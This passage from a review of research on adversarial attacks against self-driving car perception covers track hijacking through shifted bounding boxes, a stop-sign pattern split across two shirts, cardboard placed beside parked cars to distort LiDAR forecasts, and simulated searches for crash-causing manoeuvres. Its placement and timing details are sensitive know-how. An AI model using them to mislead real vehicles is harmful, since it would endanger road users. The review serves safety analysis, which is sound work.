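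Wang and colleagues presented the study at a security conference in December 2024. No independent group appears to have repeated it, and nobody seems to have published a test of the same movements against a LiDAR tracker. Later attacks on trackers have again interfered with the images. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, altered camera images in CARLA and severely disrupted SORT, StrongSORT and two related trackers by flooding them with false detections. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) used simulated blur and noise against newer trackers that carry a learned memory of each object from frame to frame. One of them, MOTR, lost 36 percentage points on a standard measure of how consistently a tracker keeps identities. The attacks were more effective in crowded scenes, where people often hide one another. Trackers with learned memory can therefore fail at association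 too, but nobody seems to have tested whether a change of walking speed is enough to cause this.

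## Experiments with printed clothing and placed objects

The walkers in the AdvTraj trials changed only their speed, not their appearance. Other researchers have changed what the sensors pick up by printing patterns on shirts, fixing a screen to a car or placing cardboard beside one. These experiments mix appearance with movement and placement, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary pedestrians. But they help show how large a perception error must be, and how long it must last, before it changes how a self-driving car behaves.

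### Missing boxes and shifted boxes

A single missed frame does little harm, because the tracker keeps an object's track through short gaps in detection. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* calculated how reliably an attacker would have to hide a car to make the tracker lose it. With a recommended setting for video at 30 frames a second, the software deletes a track after 60 frames (two seconds) without a detection. One detection in every 60 frames is enough to preserve the track, so the attacker needs a success rate above 59 in 60, or 98.3 per cent. No published attack had come close to that rate in 2019.

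Even with a 98.3 per cent chance of success in each frame, all 60 attempts would succeed only about 36 per cent of the time if the frames were independent.

The figure also depends heavily on the deletion limit. By the same reasoning, it is a little over 80 per cent with the Toronto system's limit of five misses in a row, and 90 per cent with Autoware's default of one second, or 10 frames.

Shifting a box is far more effective than hiding it. Suppose a parked car is 1.9 metres wide and the tracker accepts any match with an overlap of at least 0.3. In one frame, the detector places the car's box 1 metre too far towards the road, and in the next two frames it misses the car. The example filter from the section on tracking mathematics responds as follows:

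| Time | Detector's box | Predicted position | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 m towards the road | 0 m | 0.31 | Match, and the track starts to move |
| 0.1 s | None | 0.7 m | – | The track continues |
| 0.2 s | None | 0.9 m | – | The track continues |
| 0.3 s | Correct | 1.1 m | 0.27 | No match |

Because of the single shifted box, the software estimates that the parked car is moving at 2 metres a second. By the time the detector finds the car again, the track has moved too far away to match it. With a two-second deletion limit, the track would drift 4.5 metres into the road before the software deleted it. If the detector had missed the car in all three frames, the predicted position would have stayed on the car and the software would have matched the track to it again.

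The 2019 study tested the idea on 20 driving clips, with a tracker that used a Kalman filter and matched boxes by overlap. On average, two or three consecutive bad frames were enough to separate a track from its vehicle. With three bad frames, shifting the box worked almost every time, but hiding it worked in at most about 25 per cent of cases. A single bad frame worked in 30 or 50 per cent of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting.

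The direction of the shift also mattered, as moving parked cars into the road took fewer frames than moving cars ahead out of it. As the camera passes a parked car, the car drifts towards the edge of the image, so a shift towards the centre reverses its apparent motion. Pedestrians who turn back cause errors for the same reason. The few successes from hiding alone also involved a change of motion while the vehicle was hidden, which left the prediction in the wrong place.

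A box can also shift without any attacker. A passing cyclist who hides half the width of the parked car can move the centre of the car's box by almost half a metre. The example filter would then estimate the car's speed at about 1 metre a second. The next correct box would normally fix this error, but the track could drift away from the car if the cyclist then hid it completely.

### From edited video to a screen on a real car

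The 2019 results show how a tracker reacts to an incorrect bounding box. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could cause that error on a street, which later researchers found difficult to do.

In *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking* (2023), Ma, Wang and colleagues designed image patches that moved the box a detector draws around an object. The patches worked on nine of 10 clips against YOLOv3, a common camera detector, and on eight against Apollo's camera detector. But the researchers added the patches to the video digitally, and the patches had to change from one frame to the next, which a printed sticker can't do.

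Two years later, the same four researchers and two others tried to reproduce the patches from the 2019 study. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of about 21 per cent on edited video and zero on a real vehicle. They say the 2019 team set the positions of the shifted boxes by hand in its evaluation, so its near-perfect success rate applied only to the tracker.

Their own method succeeded in 98.1 per cent of digital tests, which covered four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 altered frames on average. StrongSORT, one of the trackers, had largely resisted people changing their walking speed in the AdvTraj trials, but it failed in 97.5 per cent of its digital tests, where the correct box was missing altogether.

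To test the attack on a real vehicle, the team mounted a 32-inch screen on the back of a car, because a printed patch couldn't change quickly enough. They filmed it from four lateral positions, against six backgrounds, and in sun, cloud and darkness, then ran the recordings through Apollo's camera detection and tracking. The attack succeeded in 79 per cent of the recordings. It worked best under cloud (87 per cent), because sunlight dimmed the screen and darkness caused glare.

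This is good evidence that a few badly placed boxes can capture a track outside a simulator. It has little bearing on pedestrians, because the attack used patterns that switched several times a second, unlike those on clothing. It also applies mainly to cars that rely on cameras. In tests on the version of Apollo that combines several sensors, the attack still worked 76.8 per cent of the time when the camera was the main sensor. When LiDAR was the main sensor, it often corrected the error.

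Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, found a similar pattern across 121 papers. In their scheme, an error has to recur in almost every frame to directly affect the forecast of where an object will go. An intermittent error can still affect the forecast if it first changes a track, because the tracker fills the gaps between bad frames. The scheme is based on expert judgement rather than measurement, but it fits the results above.

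### A stop-sign pattern on two shirts

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested whether pedestrians could make a simulated car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. Earlier researchers working on clothing had mostly tried to hide the wearer from the detector. The team also describes a simulation in which a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes made a car speed up, but that pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car.

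The new pattern was a picture of a red camellia with small changes that made image detectors more likely to classify it as a stop sign. The team designed it using the detector YOLOv5, which detected a stop sign in 32.6 per cent of test images of the altered flower, compared with 0.7 per cent for the ordinary flower.

One shirt was too small for the pattern to make the car stop. The car stopped when the team put the pattern on the face of a stop sign or on a pedestrian enlarged to an unrealistic size, but never when they put it on a pedestrian of normal size. The team therefore split the pattern across two shirts, so that the halves lined up in the camera's view.

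The team ran the tests in CARLA, at a junction where they had removed the stop sign. The car used Simlingo, a driving model that interprets camera images with a language model and turns the resulting text into driving commands. The team chose Simlingo because it was the only one of 27 driving models that stopped properly for stop signs and otherwise drove on. In some runs the pedestrians stood on the pavement, and in others they walked alongside the car at about its speed. The team counted a run as a success only if the car stopped completely and Simlingo reported a stop sign at the time.

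| Shirts | Two people walking | Two people standing | One person, walking or standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary flower | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Stop-sign pattern | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |

The team emphasizes the five stops with the full pattern. Whether the pattern caused them is much less clear. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were really equivalent. The team applied it to Simlingo's reports of signs and pedestrians but not to the stops. Applied to the stops, it gives:

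| Comparison | Stops | Probability if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, walking against standing | 5 and 0 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Walking, pattern against plain shirts | 5 and 1 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Walking, pattern against ordinary flower | 5 and 3 of 10 | 0.65 |

Only the effect of walking is too large to be easily explained by chance. The team also tested each half of the pattern and of the flower separately, and each half produced two or three stops in 10 runs with walking pairs and none with standing pairs. Across all seven kinds of shirt, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with walking pairs and in none of 70 with standing pairs, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. With walking pairs, the car stopped in 18 of 60 runs for printed shirts and one of 10 for plain shirts, a difference that could easily be chance.

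According to the team, the error persisted because the pair kept pace with the car and so stayed in view for longer. Repeated reports of a stop sign slowed the car before it reached the junction, and from a low speed, one more report could bring it to a halt. With the captured tracks in the earlier experiments, by contrast, the error persisted because a filter kept predicting it.

Walking changed the pair's placement as well as how long they stayed in view, because they started further back along the pavement than where a stop sign would stand. Slowing down for two people walking towards a junction is also reasonable in itself, and the team acknowledges that the pedestrians' presence probably made the car more cautious.

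Requiring a reported stop sign doesn't fully separate these causes, because Simlingo reported stop signs at this junction even when nobody was there, six times a run on average. It may have learned that junctions of this kind usually have one. With people present, the average number of reports per run was:

| Pedestrians | Stop signs, standing | Stop signs, walking | Pedestrians, standing | Pedestrians, walking |
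|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, plain shirts | 21.8 | 13.0 | 17.1 | 4.6 |
| Two, ordinary flower | 26.3 | 23.0 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Two, stop-sign pattern | 25.8 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| One, plain shirt | 10.1 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| One, ordinary flower | 19.2 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| One, stop-sign pattern | 18.2 | 11.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

In every row, Simlingo reported fewer stop signs when the people walked. The team measured success at this level by dividing stop-sign reports by pedestrian reports. For the pair with the pattern, walking raised this ratio from 3.1 to 13.9, but only because pedestrian reports fell more steeply than stop-sign reports. For a single pedestrian with the pattern, walking lowered the ratio from 5.2 to 2.7. Walking therefore didn't make the pattern look more like a stop sign in general. If persistence explains the stops, the timing of the reports must have mattered more than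 their number.

The drop in pedestrian reports could be important, since even the pair in plain shirts went from 17.1 reports a run to 4.6 when they walked. Single pedestrians showed no such drop. The result is hard to interpret because runs had no fixed length, so the counts may come from different numbers of frames. The reports also come from the model's text, and a pedestrian the text leaves out may still have affected the driving.

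All of these results come from one driving model at one junction in clear weather. The team chose the model because it responded reliably to stop signs, so it was probably easier to stop with a false sign than the other 26 models were.

### Cardboard beside a parked car

Placed objects can cause position and heading errors in LiDAR bounding boxes without any printed pattern. A panel close to a parked car adds laser points to the scene, and the detector may treat them as part of the car, which shifts or rotates the car's box.

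Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, measured these errors in 100 recorded scenes from nuScenes in which the car approaches a parked vehicle. They added small clusters of simulated laser points at 500 positions around each vehicle and compared the detected boxes with and without them. The box's centre mostly moved less than a metre in each direction. The headings formed separate groups, and in some of them the vehicle appeared to face the opposite way. Lou and colleagues didn't analyse size errors, because their forecasting model used only position, heading and motion.

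A position error of 1 metre can make a parked car appear to be moving. If the car's detected box shifts by 1 metre between two frames half a second apart, its apparent speed is 2 metres a second. A forecast that extends this motion over three seconds puts the car 6 metres from where it is parked, which can be right across the next lane. A reversed heading can add to the error by changing the direction of travel that the forecasting model predicts.

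The effect of an error depends heavily on its timing. Lou and colleagues tested two forecasting models that each use an object's last five recorded states. They changed one state at a time, choosing the change that would bring the forecast closest to the self-driving car's planned path. Without interference, AgentFormer's forecasts were on average 6.3 metres from the planned path. Changing the oldest state reduced this distance to 5.9 metres, and changing the newest reduced it to 3.9. Trajectron++ was even more sensitive to the newest state, and changing it reduced the distance to 2.7 metres.

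These models measure positions relative to the latest state or rely on it most heavily, so an error in that state distorts the whole forecast. This limits the finding that single bad frames seldom matter. If a box is missing from the latest frame, the tracker's prediction is still used, but a wrong box affects the forecast immediately.

Lou and colleagues then searched for positions where objects would produce the most harmful errors. They knew which detector, tracker and forecasting model the self-driving car used, and allowed for different driving speeds. With the longest search, the parked car's predicted path crossed the self-driving car's planned path in 63 per cent of cases. They call this percentage the collision rate, although no vehicles collided. With a much shorter search, more than half of 400 planned paths changed enough to count as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane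 change.

For the trials on a real road, the researchers parked a Tesla Model 3 at the roadside and stood two sheets of cardboard on tripods near it. A test car with a 32-beam LiDAR drove past at 5 or 10 kilometres an hour. A trial counted as a success if the test car's planned path changed by more than 1 metre on average.

| Position of the cardboard | Parked car on the left | Parked car on the right |
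|---|---|---|
| Chosen by their method, 5 km/h | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chosen by their method, 10 km/h | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chosen by trying many positions, 5 km/h | 3 of 5 | Not tested |
| Chosen by trying many positions, 10 km/h | 3 of 5 | Not tested |
| Random | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while random positions succeeded in none of 10, which shows that real cardboard can produce the errors the team had calculated. The team recorded the LiDAR data and then ran the driving software on it, so the emergency braking they describe occurred only in the software's plans, and the trials didn't test how a car under automatic control would respond. Both speeds were also very low for a street.

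Small changes in position weakened the effect. Moving each sheet 10 centimetres in a random direction reduced the number of successful trials from five out of five to three, and moving it 30 centimetres reduced the number to one. Two of five trials succeeded when the test car drove a metre further left, and three of five when it drove a metre further right. The false forecast could also disappear soon after the car passed the point for which the team had calculated the positions, because the bad state was then no longer the most recent.

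### Making the error last

In a follow-up study presented in 2025, *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues tried to make the effect last by looking for positions where objects would disturb the parked car's box in several consecutive frames. They compared their method with Lou and colleagues' method in 50 nuScenes scenes, again adding simulated objects to recorded data. The table shows how often the forecast crossed the planned path at four successive steps.

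| Method | Three steps before the chosen point | Two steps before | One step before | At the chosen point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | 26% | 10% | 24% | 42% |
| Yu and colleagues | 38% | 58% | 52% | 64% |

The new method did better at every step, and its advantage was largest before the car reached the chosen point. It was also less sensitive to small differences in the car's path. A 10-centimetre deviation increased the average distance between the forecast and the planned path by 3.1 metres with the older method, enough to remove most of the threat, but by only 0.3 metres with the new one. The false paths were also smoother from frame to frame, so a filter that detects sudden jumps might not reject them.

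The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. When Yu and colleagues changed one setting of their search, the rate at the chosen point went from 50 to 64, 44 and then 68 per cent. Such swings aren't surprising with only 50 scenes, but at 44 per cent the new method was hardly better than the old one.

The advantage also did not carry over to AgentFormer, a forecasting model that neither method had used in its search. Its forecast crossed the planned path in 26 per cent of scenes with the new method and 28 per cent with the old one. The new method still changed the car's plan slightly more, by 1.7 metres compared with 1.4.

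### Objects that happen to stand there

Bins, signs and bicycles stand beside parked cars on most streets, left there by people who didn't calculate their position. The random trials by Lou and colleagues are the closest available test of whether such objects could mislead a self-driving car. In one trial, the cardboard made the parked car appear to move, but in a direction that posed little threat. In another, the system predicted that the parked car would stay still. The 10 failures can't rule out an occasional success, because a true success rate of one in four would still produce 10 failures in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

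Yu and colleagues also generated many random positions in each scene and kept the most effective. The forecast still crossed the planned path in only 27 per cent of scenes, and an object in a single random position would presumably cause this less often. Zhang and colleagues likewise rate LiDAR errors of this kind as only moderately precise and moderately continuous, and think their effect on driving depends on the scene.

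Both sets of experiments used a driving system that detected objects with LiDAR alone. In a car that also has cameras, the camera images of the parked vehicle could contradict the false box. Lou and colleagues suggest that objects with a suitable shape and surface pattern might mislead both sensors, but leave that to future work.

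## Simulated searches for movements that defeat the driving system

The team that stood cardboard beside a parked Tesla used software to work out where to place it before going to the road. Other researchers have applied the same approach to moving traffic. A program changes a road user's path, generates the sensor readings the new path would produce, runs the driving software on them and keeps the changes that bring the car closest to a crash. The AdvTraj study used a similar search for its simulated walker, but targeted only the tracker.

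Some simulations use less computing power by leaving out the sensors. Researchers insert a perception error, such as a missing pedestrian or a van in the wrong place, directly into the car's list of objects and watch how the car drives. This shows which errors are dangerous, but not which movements cause them.

### AdvSim step by step

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, searched for dangerous vehicle movements in recorded city traffic. They tested 409 six-second scenes, chosen because the self-driving car could easily have hit something in them. For each scene, the program goes through these steps:

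1. It picks the vehicle closest to the self-driving car and generates 200,000 possible paths for it.
2. It discards paths that leave the road, hit another road user or collide with the route the human driver took in the recording. A safe way through the scene therefore always exists.
3. It tries one of the remaining paths and edits the LiDAR recording to match. It deletes the laser points on the vehicle's old position, fills the hole with simulated background, adds simulated points at the new position and removes everything the vehicle now hides.
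4. It gives the driving system one second of the edited recording and receives a plan for the next five seconds.
5. It scores the plan, with more points if the car would hit something or stray far from the human driver's route.
6. It estimates from the scores so far which untried path looks most promising, and tries that one next. This method is called Bayesian optimization. After 75 tries, the program keeps the path with the highest score.

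The program keeps the vehicle's movements fairly gentle, limiting acceleration and braking to 2 m/s² and sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². It can also change where the vehicle starts and turn its initial heading by up to 45 degrees, so the search covers both placement and movement.

The team tested four research systems. IL converts LiDAR and map features directly into a path, while NMP, PLT and P3 also produce detections or a map of occupied space. The table shows the percentage of scenes with a collision within five seconds.

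| System | Original scenes | Scenes found by searching against this system | Scenes found by searching against the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 20.4 | 25.2 | 21.2–26.4 |
| NMP | 14.5 | 42.2 | 17.1–24.2 |
| PLT | 12.1 | 31.6 | 9.5–22.2 |
| P3 | 8.5 | 32.0 | 6.8–14.0 |

On average, the search raised the collision rate from 13.9 to 32.8 per cent. Both rates are far higher than they would be on a street, because each system planned once and followed that plan for five seconds, while the other road users kept to their paths and never braked. A real car replans many times in five seconds. Even in the original scenes, which a human driver had got through safely, the systems hit something in 8.5 to 20.4 per cent of cases.

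The collision rate also depends on how well the program searches. When Wang and colleagues compared five search methods against P3, the rate ranged from 14.6 to 28.5 per cent. Bayesian optimization did best and took under four minutes of computing per scene. A figure like 32 per cent therefore reflects the search method as much as the car, and it does not measure how often drivers move this way.

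### Whether perception or planning failed

Perception got worse in the altered scenes, but by less than one might expect from the collision rates. Average precision fell from 81.7 to 72.7 for NMP and from 83.5 to 75.2 for PLT. P3's score for recognizing occupied space fell only from 64.9 to 63.2, even though its collision rate nearly quadrupled.

These scores can't establish the cause of a crash, because they average over every vehicle within 72 metres ahead or behind and 40 metres to either side, so missing the one vehicle that matters barely lowers them. They also leave out pedestrians, and some of the crashes involved pedestrians hidden by a vehicle. In one scene, PLT's planned path hit two hidden pedestrians at a crossroads. In another, the program changed only the movement of a bus, and the self-driving car hit a pedestrian crossing nearby.

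A more direct test would replay each crash with a correct list of objects. If the crash no longer happened, perception errors caused the original. AdvSim doesn't report such a test.

Another of its experiments shows that the scores and the crashes are only loosely connected. When the program moved five vehicles instead of one, P3's score for forecasting occupied space fell from 45.9 to 30.5, but so did its collision rate, from 32.0 to 26.9 per cent. The team suspects that plausible paths were harder to find for so many vehicles at once.

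The team also retrained P3 on scenes the search had produced. Its collision rate fell from 32.0 to 17.7 per cent on altered scenes and from 8.5 to 7.3 per cent on the original ones. Most of the improvement on altered scenes was possible without the search, since retraining on difficult scenes from real recordings had already lowered that rate to 21.1 per cent.

### Moving vehicles to spoil the view

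A search can isolate perception by testing only the detector. *V2XP-ASG* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) does this for cars that share sensor readings with each other and with roadside units. Sharing should help a car detect objects behind obstacles, so the program searches for arrangements in which sharing helps least.

The program works on still scenes in the CARLA simulator. It first chooses which three vehicles or roadside units share their readings, favouring those that contribute least to the combined picture. Then it picks three road users that are partly hidden or that hide others. It can shift each by up to 2.5 metres along and across the road and turn it by up to 45 degrees, if nothing collides. After every change, the simulator produces new LiDAR points and the program measures the detector's average precision, which it tries to minimise.

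Nothing moves in these scenes and the car doesn't drive, so the study measures lost accuracy rather than a crash rate. Any drop in the score is a perception error caused by placement and the choice of partners. *The OpenCDA Open-source Ecosystem for Cooperative Driving Automation Research* (2023) describes a run of the same program on 331 scenes. Accuracy dropped sharply for several detectors that combined readings in different ways, and for one that didn't share readings. In the paper's examples, the detector missed several vehicles.

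The limits on placement still allow some unusual scenes. A car at 45 degrees to its lane is common at a junction or in a parking space but not in the middle of a straight road, and the collision check would allow it there. Xiang and colleagues found that training on the difficult scenes improved accuracy by 12.3 per cent on such scenes and by 4 per cent on normal ones, so the detectors could at least learn to handle many of the difficult scenes.

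Newer tools make the altered scenes more realistic. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes a program that edits recorded data so that something blocks the car's view while a cooperating vehicle still sees clearly. *V2XScene* (2026) generates 3D vehicles and inserts them into driving scenes, with matching light and correct occlusion from every viewpoint. It was designed to improve detectors through better training data, but a search like AdvSim could use the same technique to produce camera images as well as laser points.

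### Legal manoeuvres that cause crashes

Some movements are physically possible, but no sane driver would make them. To rule these out, Song, Ozmen and colleagues, in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, required the attacking car to drive legally and protect itself. Their program, Acero, makes the car obey signals, keep to the correct side of the road and leave a safe gap when it follows another car or changes lanes. The car may not hit anyone, brake and accelerate at once, or use more than 60 per cent of its throttle, brakes or steering.

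Acero measures how close the self-driving car is to breaking one of seven safety rules, such as staying in its lane or keeping clear of the car ahead. For a car ahead, it calculates

time to collision = gap / closing speed

and compares the result with the time needed to react and brake. Suppose that time is 2.5 seconds. With a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 4 metres a second, the time to collision is 3 seconds, which leaves a margin of half a second. If the attacker brakes and the closing speed rises to 6 metres a second, the time to collision falls to 2 seconds and the car has broken the rule. Acero keeps the commands that shrink the margin, continues from there, and rewinds the simulation when it needs to try something else.

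The team tested two open-source systems in CARLA, using 14 driving scenes. Acero found 219 successful attacks on OpenPilot and 122 on Autoware. The team grouped these attacks into 28 distinct manoeuvres. The self-driving car hit another vehicle in 57.8 per cent of the attacks, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5 per cent, and a fixed object in 7 per cent. The rest led to a broken safety rule but no collision. These figures cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how likely such a manoeuvre is to cause a crash.

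Perception failed in at least one of the manoeuvres. The attacking car braked in front of OpenPilot, which slowed down behind it. The attacking car then sped up and followed the road to the right, but OpenPilot drove straight on, over the pavement and into a concrete wall. The attacking car had blocked the camera's view of the bend for about a second. According to Song and colleagues, a human driver would have remembered the bend, but OpenPilot uses only a limited number of past images. OpenPilot may have tracked the attacking car well but failed to detect the road hidden behind it.

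### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing instead penalizes the search for implausible movements. Researchers first used the method on systems that prevent aircraft collisions. In 2018, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. At each time step, the program chose both the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. It earned a reward for a collision and lost points for every unlikely choice, so it looked for the most probable way to cause a crash.

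The penalty follows from the assumed probabilities. If measurement noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the penalty for an error e, in metres, is

e² / (2 × 0.1²)

An error of 30 centimetres counts for 4.5 points, the same as nine errors of 10 centimetres. So for the same number of points, the program can use one large error or a small one that lasts almost a second, and it can combine either with a pedestrian who hesitates or speeds up.

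Of these searches, this one comes closest to studying pedestrians who confuse a car, because the program varies how someone walks. But it sets the measurement noise separately from the walking. If a crash occurs when a pedestrian stops just as the measurement goes wrong, it shows that the combination is dangerous but does not show whether stopping caused the error. Testing that would require the program to generate the pedestrian's sensor readings and run a real detector on them.

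### Perception error models

If the purpose is to find out how errors affect driving, realistic sensor readings may not be needed. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the sensors and detector with a perception error model. The model takes the simulator's true list of objects and changes it into the list a car might have produced:

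perceived objects = true objects + error

Apollo's driving software then receives the altered list as if it came from its own perception.

The model divides the space around the car into zones by distance and by which sensors cover them, and each zone can have its own error rates. The error also depends on the object's properties, since a large vehicle is easier to detect at a distance than a small one. The model can remove objects from zones that the sensors can't see, and it can use different settings for night or fog.

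Perception errors also persist over time. In the 2020 tests, Apollo followed a vehicle towards a red light while the vehicle dropped out of the list of detected objects at random. Separate settings controlled the share of time the vehicle was missing and the average length of the gaps, up to 10 seconds, which made it possible to compare short and long gaps at the same detection rate.

The team set these errors by hand. By 2023, Piazzoni and colleagues were fitting such errors to Apollo's output on real recordings, as in the jaywalking simulations described earlier.

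Even the fitted model uses only a pedestrian's position, visibility and whether Apollo detected them in the previous frame, not how they move. In a simulation built on this model, someone who zig-zags in plain view is therefore as easy to detect as someone who walks straight. A search for dangerous movements would find paths that lead people behind vans or into poorly covered zones, but it couldn't reveal that a particular gait or turn causes detection errors.

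### Which errors cause the most collisions

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared six kinds of error in 18,356 simulated runs. They use "hallucination" to mean any false perception. A self-driving car had to find a gap and cross a one-way street while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 kilometres an hour. The researchers altered the information that reached the software controlling the car in 9,661 runs and left it unaltered in the other 8,695.

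| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with no injection | Implied collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| One vehicle missing from the list | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| A whole region hidden | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| A vehicle that doesn't exist | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Information delayed | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Distances wrong by a constant proportion | 1.46 | 1.9% |

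Failing to detect vehicles caused the most collisions, and the last figure in the table could be due to chance. The table has no row for misclassification because Nascimento and colleagues counted it as a form of false detection and never tested it separately. All the other road users were vehicles, so the driving system had no pedestrians to mistake for vehicles.

The ranking depends heavily on the settings. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, more than the average for missing vehicles, but rotating them to the left had no clear effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while a delay of 0.29 seconds made no clear difference. The ranking might well change at another junction or at other speeds.

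Some of the errors were also far larger than a road user is likely to cause. A 25-degree rotation shifts the perceived position of a vehicle 40 metres away by 17 metres, which suggests a badly knocked sensor. By comparison, the Toronto tracker's position errors averaged between 0.2 and 0.5 metres. Even a 5-degree rotation, which shifts the same vehicle's perceived position by 3.5 metres, didn't clearly raise the odds of a collision with these vehicles.

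How long an error lasted mattered here too. Errors that came and went at random every 14.5 milliseconds multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3, while errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied them by 3.9. The second figure understates the danger of a lasting error, because the program determined at the start of each run whether one would occur, and on average only 18 per cent of those runs had one. If the remaining runs crashed as often as runs without injected errors, about one in five of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

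The study's other measure, the smallest gap between the self-driving car and the crossing vehicles, is harder to trust. It averaged 8.6 metres without error injection and about 1.7 metres less in the runs set up for lasting errors. But if only 18 per cent of those runs had an error, the average could have fallen by no more than 1.6 metres, even if the gap was zero in every run with an error. The runs without injection probably differed in some other way. The collision figures look more reliable, since collisions became more common as errors became more frequent, and error probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent gave no clear increase.

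### False objects and emergency brakes

Missing objects were also the most harmful in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, which tested automatic emergency braking and cruise control. They caused the highway collisions described earlier. False objects caused no collisions with real objects, but they triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs, and in most of these cases the false object had lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

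The researchers injected the errors into the object list, so the results apply equally to errors that no attacker caused, although the study presents them as the effects of objects that attackers place near the road. When the listed distance to an object was 20 per cent too long, the car braked half a second late on average. A single camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road makes an error of that size when a low wall hides the bottom 25 centimetres of a pedestrian's legs.

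Flicker, in which an object appeared and disappeared in successive frames, made the car alternately brake and accelerate in 52.4 per cent of runs. The figure was 61.2 per cent when another vehicle had just cut in. None of these errors had to be large, because a controller that acts on a fixed threshold can switch back and forth when its input moves slightly above and below that threshold.

The researchers then changed the controllers but not the perception system. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7 per cent. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the share of highway runs with a collision after a missed detection from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent, but journeys took 6.8 per cent longer. The study does not name the simulator or the detector, so these figures are hard to check or repeat.

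### From the simulator to the street

Simulation lets researchers run experiments that they couldn't run in traffic. Nascimento's team simulated thousands of crossings on an ordinary laptop. The simulator also provides everyone's exact position, so researchers don't need to put a GPS antenna on a pedestrian's head or draw boxes by hand. They can also repeat a run with only one thing changed.

The weak point of these searches is the simulated sensor readings. Piazzoni and colleagues consider simulated sensors not yet realistic enough for this purpose, and they cite work in which detectors trained on synthetic images did poorly on real ones, and detectors trained on real images did poorly on synthetic ones. They also report the opposing view that realism is unnecessary as long as the simulated errors have the same distribution as real ones. That approach is reasonable for testing how a car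 responds to errors, but it doesn't help find new causes of error, because researchers would first have to measure the errors that each movement produces.

Pedestrians are harder to simulate than vehicles. A vehicle keeps its shape as it moves, so AdvSim could reuse stored models at new positions. A person's outline changes with every step, but simulators commonly use a few standard walking animations. The camera detectors tested on European street images missed people with closed legs noticeably more often than people with open legs. A simulator that gives everyone the same stride could hide such differences. AdvSim, V2XP-ASG and Acero all avoided the problem by moving vehicles instead.

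The AdvTraj study tested the same trick in simulation and in a real car park, which few studies do. The trick worked far less often in the car park, partly because of human timing. Nobody has made the same comparison for the two-shirt stop sign, whose wearers stopped a car only in the CARLA simulator.

None of these studies tested a commercial robotaxi. They used OpenPilot, Autoware, Apollo and research models, which researchers could run thousands of times and inspect afterwards. AdvSim's results suggest that such failures are often specific to one system. P3 crashed in 32 per cent of the scenes found by searching against P3 itself, but in at most 14 per cent of those found by searching against another model. A robotaxi with more sensors and different training might therefore handle most of the scenes that defeat an open system, but fail in others that a search against an open system would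 not find.

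## What crash investigations and recalls show

Robotaxi companies in the United States must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, sometimes reconstructs serious crashes in detail. These records cover company systems that the simulation studies didn't test.

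The records vary widely in quality. The NTSB works from the car's own data, while in a recall filing the manufacturer usually describes its own defect in a few sentences. Some of the best-known stories about perception errors in self-driving cars have no official record.

| Case | What the road user did | What went wrong first | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | A woman pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk | Misclassification, with a class that kept changing | Very good: federal investigation using the car's data |
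| Waymo, Phoenix, 2023 | A tow truck pulled a pickup backwards and at an angle | Wrong prediction of the pickup's motion | Good: recall filing and two crash reports |
| Cruise, San Francisco, March 2023 | An articulated bus pulled out and stopped | Wrong prediction of the rear section's motion | Fair: recall filing and the company's explanation |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | A pedestrian ended up under the car after another driver hit her | Wrong reading of the collision, and no track of the pedestrian | Good: recall filing and a technical investigation that the company paid for |
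| Volvo, Australia, 2017 | Kangaroos hopped | Distance error | Weak: remarks to a broadcaster |
| Google, Austin, 2015 | A cyclist balanced at a junction without putting a foot down | Unclear | Very weak: the cyclist's own account |

### Uber in Tempe

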